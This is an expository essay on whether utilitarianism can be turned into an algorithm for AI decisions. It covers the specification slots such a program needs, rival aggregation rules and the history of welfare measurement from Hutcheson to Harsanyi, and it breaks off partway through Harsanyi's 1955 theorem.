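# Can utilitarianism be turned into an algorithm for AI decisions, and what must be specified to do so

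## What a machine needs before it can rank outcomes by welfare

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories that judge acts by the welfare they bring about, counting everyone's welfare equally. Welfare is how well a life or an outcome goes for the individual concerned. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick gave the theory its classic form in works first published in 1789, 1861 and 1874. Its main rivals are deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties, and virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Utilitarianism looks closer to a calculation than either because it compares outcomes by a quantity.

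This makes it attractive in machine ethics, which Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, describe as concerned with making machines behave acceptably toward people. The strongest form of the claim is that a utilitarian machine needs only a metric of better and worse, which it uses to rank outcomes and choose the act that leads to the best one, without making any moral judgement. Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, comes close to this claim by referring to the "inherently algorithmic nature" of consequentialism, the wider family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes. On Della Foresta's account, states of the world can be ranked without first introducing the concept of a right act, and the right act then follows from the ranking and can always be computed by a machine.

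Utilitarianism does seem easier to program than other ethical theories. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* argues that a robot can estimate consequences by simulating itself and its surroundings, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot with an ethics of duty or virtue. Reducing Suffering's *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* adds that other theories depend on distinctions, such as that between killing someone and letting someone die, which a programmer would have to define and a consequentialist can drop. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (Burton, Koenig and colleagues, 2017) reports that students consistently find utilitarianism the most usable of the ethical theories.

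These arguments are mostly about what a utilitarian program can leave out, but Della Foresta's own example shows how much it must include. Two self-driving cars, one with five occupants and one with a single occupant, face a collision with a third car. If the car with one occupant drives itself off the road, the other can swerve to safety, and Della Foresta concludes that the two cars must do this because it harms the fewest people. This metric counts only the number of people harmed, so a death and a broken arm weigh the same. Della Foresta calls the scenario simplistic, and a better metric would distinguish the two injuries, but someone has to supply that metric and decide how much worse the death is.

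### The parts of the theory and the slots of the program

*Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, breaks utilitarianism into four parts. Under consequentialism, only the value of outcomes ultimately matters. Under welfarism, that value depends wholly on the welfare of the individuals in the outcome. Impartiality means that a given amount of welfare has the same value whoever enjoys it, and aggregationism means that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives in it.

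A person can accept some of these parts without the others. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, treats utilitarianism as a special case of welfarism, so someone may think that only welfare matters and still refuse to judge outcomes by its sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides the classic theory further, into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent.

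Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, listed four things that a consequentialist robot would need: a way to describe the situation, a way to generate possible actions, a way to predict what each action would lead to, and a way to evaluate the result. Gips located the ethics in the evaluation and wrote it as a weighted sum, w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, where p is a person's pleasure, happiness or goodness and w is the weight given to that person. An egoist sets every weight but their own to zero, while a utilitarian makes all the weights equal. Gips also asked who should count as a person, and the candidates included strangers, fetuses, whales and robots.

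Taking Gips's evaluation step apart gives a program with seven slots. The table sets them beside what the four parts of utilitarianism provide.

| Slot | What has to go in | What utilitarianism provides |
|---|---|---|
| Set of options | The acts to compare | Nothing |
| Prediction of outcomes | What would follow from each act, and how probably | Nothing; this takes evidence |
| Those who count | The people or other beings whose welfare enters | Equal weight for all who have welfare, but no list of them |
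| Welfare measure | How well each outcome goes for each of them | The view that only welfare matters, but no account of what welfare is |
| Common scale | A rule that makes different people's numbers comparable | The assumption that there is such a scale |
| Aggregation function | The rule that turns everyone's numbers into one ranking | The sum |
| Rule for choosing | The step from the ranking to an act | A preference for better outcomes |

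Utilitarianism fully specifies only how to aggregate welfare. It leaves even the standard for judging acts partly open, since a utilitarian may demand the best act, accept any act that is good enough, or, like scalar utilitarians, rank acts as better or worse without classifying them as right or wrong.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) codes act utilitarianism, the version that applies the theory to each act separately, as a single formula. Utility is a real number, gained or lost as the world moves from one state to the next. The program multiplies each possible utility by its probability and adds up the results. The formula accepts any real numbers, which makes it good code but also means it cannot determine where the numbers should come from.

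*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) models the world as a network of morally relevant entities. Its welfare function adds a term for every entity and a term for every link through which one entity affects another, then sums the result over time, multiplying by a discount factor between 0 and 1 at each step. The paper takes all of this as given because its subject is what an agent should do when it lacks the computing power to evaluate everything. The discount factor keeps an endless sum finite, but it also makes later welfare count for less. At a factor of 0.97 a year, welfare a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as welfare today. This conflicts with impartiality, one of the four parts of utilitarianism, which *Types of Utilitarianism* takes to include indifference to when people live.

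*Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) describes a utilitarian module that counts only humans and measures their welfare by the five needs in Maslow's hierarchy, a psychological theory of motivation. Users can delete needs, so someone with "a disposition against the value of love" can remove love, and the module will still maximise every other kind of happiness. The paper presents Maslow's list as what psychology has found to satisfy people's preferences, so the program includes a contested view of what makes a life go well as if it were an empirical finding.

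Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed 48 ethical machines and found that consequences are hard to identify, utility is hard to define, and adding utilities may be inappropriate even when each consequence has one. They note that programmers often measure utility by the number of survivors in simple puzzles. Real cases need a richer measure, such as the quality-adjusted life year (a year of life weighted by the patient's health), and the choice of measure can change the outcome.

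### Pleasure or preference

Utilitarians have traditionally defined welfare in one of two ways. Hedonistic utilitarians, such as Bentham, hold that welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. Preference utilitarians hold that it consists of people getting what they want.

Philosophers often separate hedonistic from preference utilitarianism with Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user a lifetime of convincing and delightful illusions of friends, prizes and achievements. If pleasure were all that mattered, it would seem irrational to refuse. Many people would refuse because they want real friends and real achievements, and a preference utilitarian can count that against plugging them in. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, gives the more everyday example of a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling.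 A household robot that ranked outcomes by comfort would press the monk to eat, while one that ranked them by his preferences would let him fast.

Preferences are useful to a programmer because they show up in behaviour. Tomasik points out that hedonists have wide latitude in deciding how much suffering an experience contains, while a preference utilitarian generally has to respect what people choose. But people choose badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants to drink a glass of acid, thinking it is beer. The usual solution is to count idealised preferences, meaning what the person would want with better information and more reflection. Tomasik, who leans toward this view, concedes that there is more than one way to idealise and that the results may differ significantly, so the programmer must also choose which way to use.

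Neither version meets the next requirement, a common scale for comparing different people's welfare. A program can learn what Jones and Smith each prefer by offering them choices, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this does not reveal whether Jones's preference is stronger than Smith's. Gips had the same worry about pleasure, and called it "a tremendous problem of measurement".

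### One set of numbers, three winners

Suppose only the aggregation function is missing. The options are listed, the predictions are certain, everyone agrees that three people count, and their welfare is measured on a common scale with a meaningful zero.

| Option | Welfare of the three people | Sum | Worst-off person | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 1 | 21 | 1 | 100 |
| B | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 5 | 125 |
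| C | 8, 8, 3 | 19 | 3 | 192 |

Given identical facts, three programs rank different outcomes first. One that adds up everyone's welfare numbers puts A first. One that uses leximin, which ranks outcomes by the worst-off person and breaks ties by the next worst-off, and so on up, puts B first. One that uses Nash welfare, the product of everyone's welfare numbers measured from a fixed zero point, puts C first.

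Each rule is open to objection. Sen objects that the sum lets the smallest gain in the total outweigh the most blatant inequality. For example, it ranks 10, 10, 1 above 7, 7, 6.9 because the total is 0.1 higher. Leximin may err in the opposite direction, since it ranks 5, 5, 5 above 100, 100, 4.9. The product avoids both results, but one can still ask why different people's welfare should be multiplied together.

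A utilitarian could fairly answer that the aggregation slot was never open, because adding is part of what utilitarianism means. But the judgement was then made earlier, when someone chose utilitarianism over other welfarist theories, and the other slots are unchanged. The choice of common scale can still change the ranking. If the third person's numbers are multiplied by 2.5, as if that person's welfare had been recorded on a finer scale, the sums become 22.5, 22.5 and 23.5, and C wins. If they are multiplied by 4, the sums are 24, 30 and 28, and B wins. Addition can therefore favour any of the three options, depending on the size of one person's unit. Sen noted that a defender of the sum can always scale people's utilities until equal gains have equal moral importance. This moves the moral judgement into the scaling, and the theory then meets little resistance, "mainly because it says so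 little".

Multiplying one person's numbers by 4 doesn't change the ranking by product, because it multiplies all three products by 4. But the ranking does depend on the zero point. Adding 10 to the third person's welfare in every option makes the products 1,100, 375 and 832, which puts A first. The same addition raises every sum by 10, so the ranking by sum stays the same.

### Neutral choices

These cases suggest a test for any choice in the specification. A choice is neutral if changing it would not change which option the machine ranks first. In the example above, replacing the sum with the average is neutral, because dividing 21, 15 and 19 by three leaves A ahead. Multiplying everybody's numbers by ten is also neutral. Replacing the sum with leximin is not neutral, because it changes which option ranks first.

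People can use this test without knowing the correct moral theory. They run the program twice, changing one entry, and compare the top-ranked outcomes. If the outcomes match, a dispute about that entry can be postponed. If they differ, whoever chose the entry has decided the case, rather than the arithmetic.

Only defensible alternatives should count, because an absurd one will change almost any ranking. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas, and there is no need to run the program with that theory. Deciding which alternatives are defensible also takes judgement, though less than deciding which is right. It is easy enough for leximin and preference utilitarianism, which have serious advocates.

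Whether a choice about how to measure or combine welfare affects the ranking also depends on the case, so a choice that made no difference in a thousand decisions may determine the next one. Tomasik estimates that his own selfish preferences match his own happiness perhaps 90% of the time, and in those cases a program could use either measure. It could not do so for the monk, whose preferences and happiness conflict. Similarly, average and total welfare can rank options differently when the options contain different numbers of people.

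A choice can also fail the test without being a moral choice. A different forecast of a medicine's effects may well change which treatment comes first, but that disagreement is factual, and a trial can resolve it. The failures that bear on the claim being tested are those that would remain if everyone agreed on the facts, as everyone did about A, B and C.

### Three readings of the question

Whether utilitarianism can become an algorithm is really several questions, and people who disagree about the answer are often answering different ones.

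One question is whether anyone can write the code. The evidence includes JEREMY, an early program that calculates pleasure, and the expected-utility formula in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*. Researchers still dispute how far such code can extend beyond small problems whose options and outcomes the programmer has listed in advance.

Another question is whether the code, once written, can run without further moral input. This is a stronger requirement, since it means that no new case will force someone to go back and decide who counts, what welfare is, or how to compare two people whom the original scale did not cover. Della Foresta's claim that the right act is always computable is true only if the code meets this requirement, and showing that a program runs does not establish that it does.

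The last question is whether people can make the moral input explicit, with every judgement the program relies on written in the specification, where others can read it and object. Someone could answer no to the second question and yes to this one. Gips hoped for something similar, expecting that trying to program ethical theories would reveal the assumptions built into them. Habit is as much an obstacle as logic. Burton and colleagues observe that computer scientists use the sum of individual utilities as their measure of social welfare "often without reflecting" on other ways to think about social good, and people are unlikely to document a choice they didn't notice making.

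All three differ from the question of whether the machine itself makes moral judgements. Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, argues that a system which treats every moral question as one about maximising utility does not make them, since it cannot question whether maximising utility is right. Even if Sparks is right, the program would still return A, B or C, and the people who filled in the slots would have to consider whether maximising utility is right.

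## From measured pleasure to preference orderings, 1725 to 1951

Philosophers were writing formulas for morality long before computers could run them. In 1725 the Irish-born philosopher Francis Hutcheson published *An Inquiry into the Original of our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue*. Leidhold, its modern editor, records that the first edition's title page advertised an "attempt to introduce a mathematical calculation in subjects of morality". Hutcheson held that the best action produces the greatest happiness for the greatest numbers, and he then tried to calculate the virtue of the person who performs it.

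Hutcheson's central formula is M = B × A, where M is the public good that a person produces, B is their benevolence and A is their ability. Dividing by ability gives B = M/A, so someone who could produce 100 units of public good and produces 60 has a benevolence of 0.6. Hutcheson then corrected for self-interest. If 20 of the 60 units came from the hope of private gain, benevolence falls to (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. If the person gave up a private advantage of 20 to act, it rises to 0.8. Nobody can do more than their ability allows, so perfect virtue is a score of 1. Hutcheson concluded that an honest trader could be as heroic as a prince.

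These numbers are ratings of character, but a program that ranks outcomes needs M, which Hutcheson gave no way to measure. He did say that M depends on the amount of happiness, the number of people who enjoy it, and how needy they are, so that a gift from rich to poor usually adds more happiness than it takes away. He also allowed the "Dignity, or moral Importance of Persons" to make up for small numbers of people, but didn't say at what rate. By the fourth edition of the *Inquiry*, in 1738, he had removed some of the mathematics, which on second thoughts "appear'd useless" and had displeased some readers.

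Bentham came closer to a procedure. He did not know Hutcheson's version of the greatest-happiness formula, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham*, and more plausibly found the phrase in the Italian law reformer Cesare Beccaria. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham listed seven circumstances that determine the value of a pleasure or pain:

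- its intensity
- its duration
- its certainty
- its nearness in time
- its fecundity, or the chance that more of the same kind will follow
- its purity, or the chance that the opposite kind will not follow
- its extent, or the number of people it affects

To evaluate an act, one values each pleasure and pain it initially produces for one person, then each pleasure and pain that follows from those. Subtracting the pains from the pleasures gives that person's balance. One repeats this for everyone affected and adds up the balances. Bentham did not expect anyone to do all this before every decision, but he thought people's judgements would be more exact the closer they came to it.

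Of Bentham's dimensions of pleasure and pain, a clock can measure duration, a probability can express certainty, and extent is the number of people affected. Nearness in time needs a discount rate, which Bentham did not supply, and intensity has no unit. Suppose a town could hold a festival that 300 people would enjoy for four hours and that would keep 20 neighbours awake for the same four hours. That makes 1,200 person-hours of enjoyment and 80 of distress. Whoever does the sum has to decide how intense an hour of distress is compared with an hour of enjoyment, and the festival is worth holding as long as the distress is less than 15 times as intense.

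Bentham's own evidence also leaves out intensity. He argued that people already reason as he proposed, since the price of an estate depends on how long, how certainly and how soon the buyer will have it. But he conceded that buyers never consider how intense the land's pleasures will be, because that depends on how each owner uses it.

Some critics doubt that the subtraction makes sense even for one person. Simmons (1986), in *The Quantification of 'Happiness' in Utilitarianism*, argues that pleasure and suffering do not fit on a single scale, so "more pleasure" and "less suffering" are separate aims that someone has to weigh against each other when they conflict. If so, no facts about the visitors and neighbours would give the town a ratio of 15, or any other number.

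### A unit of pleasure, and who gets more of everything

William Stanley Jevons brought Bentham's dimensions into economics in *The theory of political economy*, first published in 1871, where he adopted the first four as the way to estimate pleasure and pain as magnitudes. He was much less confident about measuring them, and *Economic essays* quotes a passage in which he hesitates to say that people would ever have the means to measure feelings directly.

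Francis Ysidro Edgeworth, another economist, thought psychology had supplied the missing unit. Gustav Fechner and others in Germany had been studying the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in weight or brightness that a person can detect. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth proposed the just perceivable increment of pleasure as the unit of intensity. A quantity of happiness is then the number of increments above zero, multiplied by the time they last and the number of people who feel them. Ten people at five increments above zero for two hours have 100 units between them, and so do ten people at ten increments for one hour.

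Under this rule, one person feeling one unit of pleasure for one unit of time is to "count for one". Utilitarians usually use that phrase about people, but Edgeworth applied it to units of pleasure, so a person who can feel more pleasure makes a bigger difference to the total.

Edgeworth admitted that treating every increment as equal was "a first principle incapable of proof", and compared it to the assumption in probability theory that indistinguishable cases are equally likely. The assumption matters most when he applies it to different people. Suppose Ada can distinguish 40 steps between no pleasure and the greatest pleasure she ever feels, while Ben can distinguish 20. One option puts Ada at 40 and Ben at 5, for a total of 45. Another puts Ada at 25 and Ben at 18, for a total of 43. Edgeworth's unit favours the first option. But Ada may only be better at telling her feelings apart, like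 a thermometer with twice as many marks over the same range. If each person's full range counts as 1, the first option scores 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and the second scores 0.625 + 0.9 = 1.525, so the second wins. There are arguments for both scales, so choosing between them is not neutral.

In a later passage of *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth imagined a device that continuously records the height of a person's pleasure, so that the area under the curve gives their happiness over a period. Even if such a device counted Ada's and Ben's steps of pleasure perfectly, it would not show whether one of hers equals one of his.

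Edgeworth was more interested in distribution. He asked how to divide a fixed quantity of means, chiefly wealth, so as to produce the most happiness. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, reconstructs the answer from an earlier book of 1877, where each individual's pleasure is

π = k(f(y) − f(β)).

Here y is the means the individual receives, β is the threshold below which they feel no pleasure, and k is their "capacity for pleasure". The function f rises with means but gets flatter, since an extra pound adds less pleasure for someone who already has many.

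In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), Edgeworth derived the distribution by imagining means handed out in small portions, each to whoever would get the most additional pleasure from it. The first portions go to the people with the highest capacity for pleasure. As they get richer, each further portion adds less to their pleasure, until the next portion would add more if it went to the next most capable people, who then start to receive some too. The process ends when a further portion would add the same amount of pleasure wherever it went.

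Shares are equal if everyone has the same k and unequal otherwise. Suppose f is a logarithm, the form Fechner used for sensation, and two people with k = 3 and k = 1 have 100 units of means to share. The total k₁ log y₁ + k₂ log y₂ is greatest when k₁/y₁ = k₂/y₂, which gives the first person 75 units and the second 25. The second person receives less because they get less pleasure from any given amount of means. Edgeworth compared the problem to dividing fuel among engines of different efficiency. He made an exception for famine, when he expected that even people with different k should get equal shares, because no amount of refined pleasure at the top could balance starvation at the bottom.

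The result depends on the values of k, which Edgeworth had no measurements to supply. He said that some of his applications rested on "supposed, rather than ascertained" differences. He assumed that capacity for pleasure rises with evolution, and used this to find utilitarian grounds for the privilege of "civilised above savage", of birth, of talent and of the male sex. He thought that people with a greater capacity for happiness might deserve extra votes. In his model of population, no one below a certain capacity should have children, though he warned that such rules rested on very abstract tendencies and would need changing in practice. He also advised caution about letting every man and woman count for one until there was a science for measuring pleasure, but the lack of such a science was an equally good reason for caution about counting them unequally.

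Historians disagree about how deep the problem goes. According to Baccini, Peter Newman thinks Edgeworth added the social prejudices of his time to a utilitarian theory that had been harmless. Baccini replies that the theory was built for inequality from the start. Edgeworth first introduced k to compare humans with a famous gorilla, Mr. Pongo, and once the idea looked like natural science, he extended it to races, sexes and classes. The algebra supports Newman, because equal values of k produce equal shares. But k can have two meanings, which explains how the extension could pass for science. If k = 3 means that someone gets three times as much pleasure from the same income, it is a factual claim about that person, which may be true or false. If it means that their pleasure matters three times as much, it is a moral weight, like the w in Gips's formula for a robot. Both produce the same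 75–25 split, and a program can't determine which meaning was intended from the 3 alone.

### Robbins and the turn to orderings

By the 1930s many economists wanted to do without these numbers. Lionel Robbins gave the best-known reason in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He argued that two people's choices show what each prefers but not whose preference is stronger, and that asking them doesn't help because neither can compare their own feelings with the other's. He concluded that observation cannot support statements such as "a pound is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one", which economists had been using to argue for redistribution.

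In a 1938 article, Robbins illustrated the point with a story about an official in India who explained Bentham's principles to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. If he were right, Edgeworth's formula with a logarithm would give him ten elevenths of whatever the two had to share. Robbins had no sympathy for the Brahmin and preferred to treat people's capacities as equal. But he did not think he could prove the Brahmin wrong scientifically, so he regarded equal capacity as an ethical assumption.

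This claim is narrower than the one often attributed to Robbins. He accepted that everyone compares other people's satisfactions in daily life, as a parent does when deciding which child gets the last slice of cake, but he objected to presenting the comparison as a finding. Widening the evidence from behaviour to faces, words and nervous systems would still require an assumption, such as the rule Edgeworth cited from the psychologist Alexander Bain that identical outward signs show identical inner states. The rule is sensible, but observation cannot check it, because nobody has ever observed two people's inner states side by side.

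Economists kept the preference ordering, a ranking of outcomes as better, worse or equal for one person. An ordering is complete if it ranks every pair of outcomes, and transitive if it contains no cycles, so that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. If the list of outcomes is finite, these two properties guarantee that the person has a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. One can construct it by numbering the outcomes from worst to best.

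Infinite sets of outcomes require a further condition, continuity, which means roughly that very small changes in an outcome do not cause jumps in its ranking. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) cites Gerard Debreu's theorem, which gives the general result. For example, a person might refuse to give up any liberty for any amount of comfort, and compare comfort only between outcomes with equal liberty. These preferences are complete and transitive, but no assignment of real numbers can represent them if both goods vary continuously.

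If one utility function represents a person's preferences, infinitely many others do too. Any strictly increasing transformation, such as doubling positive numbers, squaring them or taking their logarithms, preserves their order. The numbers are called ordinal because they represent only that order. They are enough to predict what one person will choose, but adding them across people is useless. Suppose Ann prefers a park to a library and Ben prefers the library. Ann's numbers are 3 for the park and 1 for the library, and Ben's are 1 and 4. The sums are 4 for the park and 5 for the library, so the library wins. Squaring Ann's numbers gives 9 and 1, which represent her preference equally well, but the sums become 10 and 5, so the park wins.

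The Pareto principle still applies, because it needs only orderings. It ranks one outcome above another if someone is better off and no one is worse off. But it leaves most pairs unranked. If ten people each chose between two options independently and with equal odds, they would all agree on only about one pair in 512. By this principle, a policy that cured a thousand patients but cost one unwilling taxpayer a penny would be neither better nor worse than doing nothing.

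### One person's scale, from lotteries

In the second edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1947), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences among lotteries can determine a utility scale that represents more than the order in which a person ranks outcomes. This recovered part of the ability to measure utility that economists had given up.

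Suppose Maya prefers playing in an orchestra to teaching, and teaching to working in an office. We set the utility of the orchestra job at 1 and the office job at 0. She then chooses between teaching for certain and a lottery that gives her the orchestra job with probability p and the office job otherwise. She prefers the lottery when p is close to 1 and teaching when p is close to 0. At some p in between she is indifferent, and if that p is 0.7, teaching has a utility of 0.7.

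These numbers predict Maya's other choices only if her preferences among lotteries are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Continuity guarantees that the point of indifference exists. Independence means that if she prefers one prize to another, she also prefers any lottery containing the first to an otherwise identical lottery containing the second. The economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953 that many thoughtful people violate independence. According to the theorem, anyone who meets all four conditions always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of the prizes' utilities, each weighted by the prize's probability. A 60 per cent chance of the orchestra and a 40 per cent chance of the office has an expected utility of 0.6, which is lower than the utility of teaching, so Maya will choose to teach.

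Squaring the utilities is no longer allowed, because it would lower teaching to 0.49 while leaving the lottery at 0.6, wrongly predicting that Maya prefers the lottery. The only changes that preserve all the predictions are adding a constant to every utility and multiplying every utility by the same positive number. Maya's scale therefore has an arbitrary zero and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, but the relative size of its gaps is fixed, which makes it a cardinal scale. On every permitted version, the step from office to teaching is 7/3 as large as the step from teaching to the orchestra.

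These numbers still don't show how Maya's utility compares with anyone else's. Suppose Tom ranks the jobs in the same order and is also indifferent at 0.7. Only one of them can have the orchestra job, and the other must take the office job. Total utility is 1 either way, so the two assignments are tied. But if one person's numbers run from 0 to 2 instead, that person should get the orchestra job, because the total is then 2 rather than 1. All three sets of numbers predict the same choices by both people, so no lottery that either of them accepts or refuses could show which set is right.

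It is also disputed whether 0.7 measures how good teaching would be for Maya, since the number may partly reflect her dislike of gambling. John Harsanyi's 1953 argument for adding utilities depends on the answer.

### Arrow's theorem

An election can combine people's preferences without adding utilities, using ballots that only rank the options. Someone who accepted Robbins's objection might therefore replace the utilitarian sum with a voting rule. Kenneth Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) showed that there is a limit to how good such a rule can be.

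Majority voting shows the difficulty. Suppose three voters rank three options as follows.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, voters 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and voters 2 and 3 prefer Z to X. So X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each voter's preferences are transitive. If a program compared two options and then matched the winner against the third, the order of comparison would determine the result. The program would return Z if it began with X and Y, X if it began with Y and Z, and Y if it began with X and Z.

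Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. He looked for a rule that takes everyone's orderings of three or more options and returns one complete and transitive ordering for the whole group. In the form that became standard after his second edition of 1963, the rule has to meet four conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** it works for every combination of individual orderings.
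- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how the group ranks two options depends only on how the individuals rank those two.
- **No dictator:** there is no individual whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever everybody else prefers.

No rule for a finite group of two or more people meets all four. Majority voting satisfies the listed conditions, but it can produce a cycle instead of an ordering. Scoring rules avoid cycles but violate independence. Suppose each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. Three voters rank X, Y, Z, and two rank Y, Z, X. Y wins with 7 points to 6 for X. If Z drops out and the voters score the other two options 1 and 0, X beats Y by 3 to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y.

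Arrow's theorem does not show that utilitarianism is impossible, because Arrow's rule receives only orderings and the sum of everyone's welfare needs numbers. Given those numbers, the sum meets his other conditions. It always produces a complete and transitive ordering, works for any combination of welfare numbers, follows unanimous preferences, has no dictator, and ranks X against Y using only the welfare that people get from X and Y.

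The three voters in the cycle show how much the orderings leave out. Both sets of welfare numbers below fit their ballots.

| Voter | First set: X, Y, Z | Second set: X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 9, 0 | 10, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 10, 1 | 8, 10, 9 |
| 3 | 9, 8, 10 | 9, 0, 10 |
| Sum | 19, 27, 11 | 27, 11, 19 |

A utilitarian chooses Y in the first case and X in the second, with no cycle in either. Arrow's rule must give the same answer in both cases because the ballots are the same. He imposed this requirement deliberately, agreeing with Robbins that comparisons of utility between people have no meaning. So the theorem gives no independent reason to reject such comparisons. It shows the consequences of excluding them, and someone who finds those consequences unacceptable can take that as a reason to allow comparisons again, as Amartya Sen did in 1970.

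Berdoz and Wattenhofer's proposed AI policymaker also receives utilities instead of orderings, while keeping conditions close to Arrow's. The rules that meet these conditions form a family that includes the average, the product and the welfare of the worst-off person. The choice among them depends mostly on which comparisons the utilities are meant to support.

### Whether every pair has a ranking

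Robbins, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Arrow disagreed with Bentham about what people can measure, but the later theory kept one of the assumptions behind his sum, that any two outcomes can be ranked. Edgeworth made this an axiom that all pleasures are commensurable, and in the later theory it became the completeness of preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that completeness was open to doubt.

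Arguments against completeness, the assumption that any two options are either ranked or equal, often use a choice between careers. Suppose Lena can become a lawyer or a clarinettist and, after long thought, prefers neither. If the two careers were exactly equal for her, any small improvement to one would make her prefer it, so she would choose law if it paid £1,000 a year more. But she may well still have no preference after the raise. In that case the original careers were not equal, although neither was better. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some valuable options are incomparable in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some consequentialists, following James Griffin and Ruth Chang, also accept this view and so allow for moral dilemmas that have no resolution.

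One reply is that one career would be better for Lena, but she can't tell which because she doesn't know how either would turn out. This is surely true of many hard choices. It is less convincing when there is nothing left to find out, as when someone has tasted two wines, prefers neither, and still prefers neither when the first becomes slightly cheaper. John Broome argues instead that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. On that view, there may be no fact about which career is better until the term is made more precise. Making it fully precise would produce a complete ranking, but a programmer would have to decide how to do that.

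Defenders of completeness also argue that gaps in a person's preferences cost them money. Suppose Lena has the law job with the extra £1,000. She has no preference between that and music, so she could swap. She also has no preference between music and the law job without the £1,000, so she could swap again, ending up with the same job and £1,000 less. Someone with incomplete preferences therefore needs a rule for using them, but the rule can be modest. If Lena remembers the options she has given up and never accepts anything worse than one of them, she will refuse the second swap without having to rank law against music.

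The most practical reply is that people and machines have to act anyway, but they can act without believing that one outcome is better. A hospital with one free bed and two patients will give the bed to one of them, whatever philosophers say about comparing their needs. It could draw lots or ask a doctor to decide, and either way it would treat the patients differently from a hospital whose program had found that one of them had the stronger claim.

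A program usually ranks every pair of outcomes, as completeness requires, because it stores the value of each outcome as a single real number, and any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger. To allow gaps in the ranking, a programmer could store several numbers for each outcome, one for each defensible way of valuing it, and have the program call an outcome better only if it is at least as high on all of them and higher on some. If one treatment scores 6 for pain relief and 4 for mobility, and another scores 4 and 6, this program would report that neither is better. A program with a single number would have to weight the two goods first, and would choose the first treatment if pain relief had more than half the weight and the second if it had less.

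## Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities, from 1953

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had used lotteries to define a separate utility scale for each person, and the economist John Harsanyi thought this was nearly enough to justify adding people's utilities together. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham told his readers to sum everyone's pleasures and pains without arguing for summing in particular, and that Mill did not even state the claim explicitly. Harsanyi published one argument for summing in 1953 and another in 1955. If either works as he intended, rationality determines the aggregation function, and whoever programs a utilitarian machine does not have to make a moral choice about which one to use.

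### An equal chance of being anyone

In 1953 Harsanyi imagined an observer who must choose how to arrange a society without knowing which member they will be, with an equal chance of taking anyone's place. In 1955 he added that the observer would take on that person's attitudes and tastes along with their circumstances. He held that one arrangement is morally better than another if a rational and sympathetic observer in this position would prefer it.

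Each arrangement is then a lottery over lives, and its expected utility is the average of everyone's utilities. If the number of people is fixed, this average ranks arrangements in the same order as the sum. If the numbers in the earlier options A (10, 10, 1), B (5, 5, 5) and C (8, 8, 3) are the observer's utilities, the observer chooses A. John Rawls used a similar veil of ignorance in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but he did not let the people behind it use probabilities. He argued that they would choose the arrangement whose worst position is best, which here is B. Not knowing who one will be therefore leads to the sum only when combined with a particular way of handling risk.

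The observer also has to compare people. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses the example of Ann, who likes bananas most and coconuts least. Suppose her scale puts a coconut at 0, an apple at 0.6 and a banana at 1. The observer accepts this ranking when imagining life as Ann, but must still decide how good it is to be Ann with a banana compared with being someone else. One observer might place Ann's coconut at 0.1 and her banana at 0.9, so being Ann with an apple is worth 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58. Another might place them at 0.4 and 0.6, so it is worth 0.52. Both respect Ann's ranking, but the first gives four times as much weight to any change in which fruit she gets.

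Giving the observer an equal chance of being each person is an ethical postulate, although *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi as writing that the average follows "without any additional ethical postulates". An observer with a nine in ten chance of being a landowner and a one in ten chance of being a tenant could satisfy every axiom of expected utility, and would give the landowner nine times as much weight as the tenant.

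### The aggregation theorem

The 1955 argument does without the observer. It has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries, from worse to better for that person, meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- The moral ranking of lotteries, from worse to better overall, meets the same conditions.
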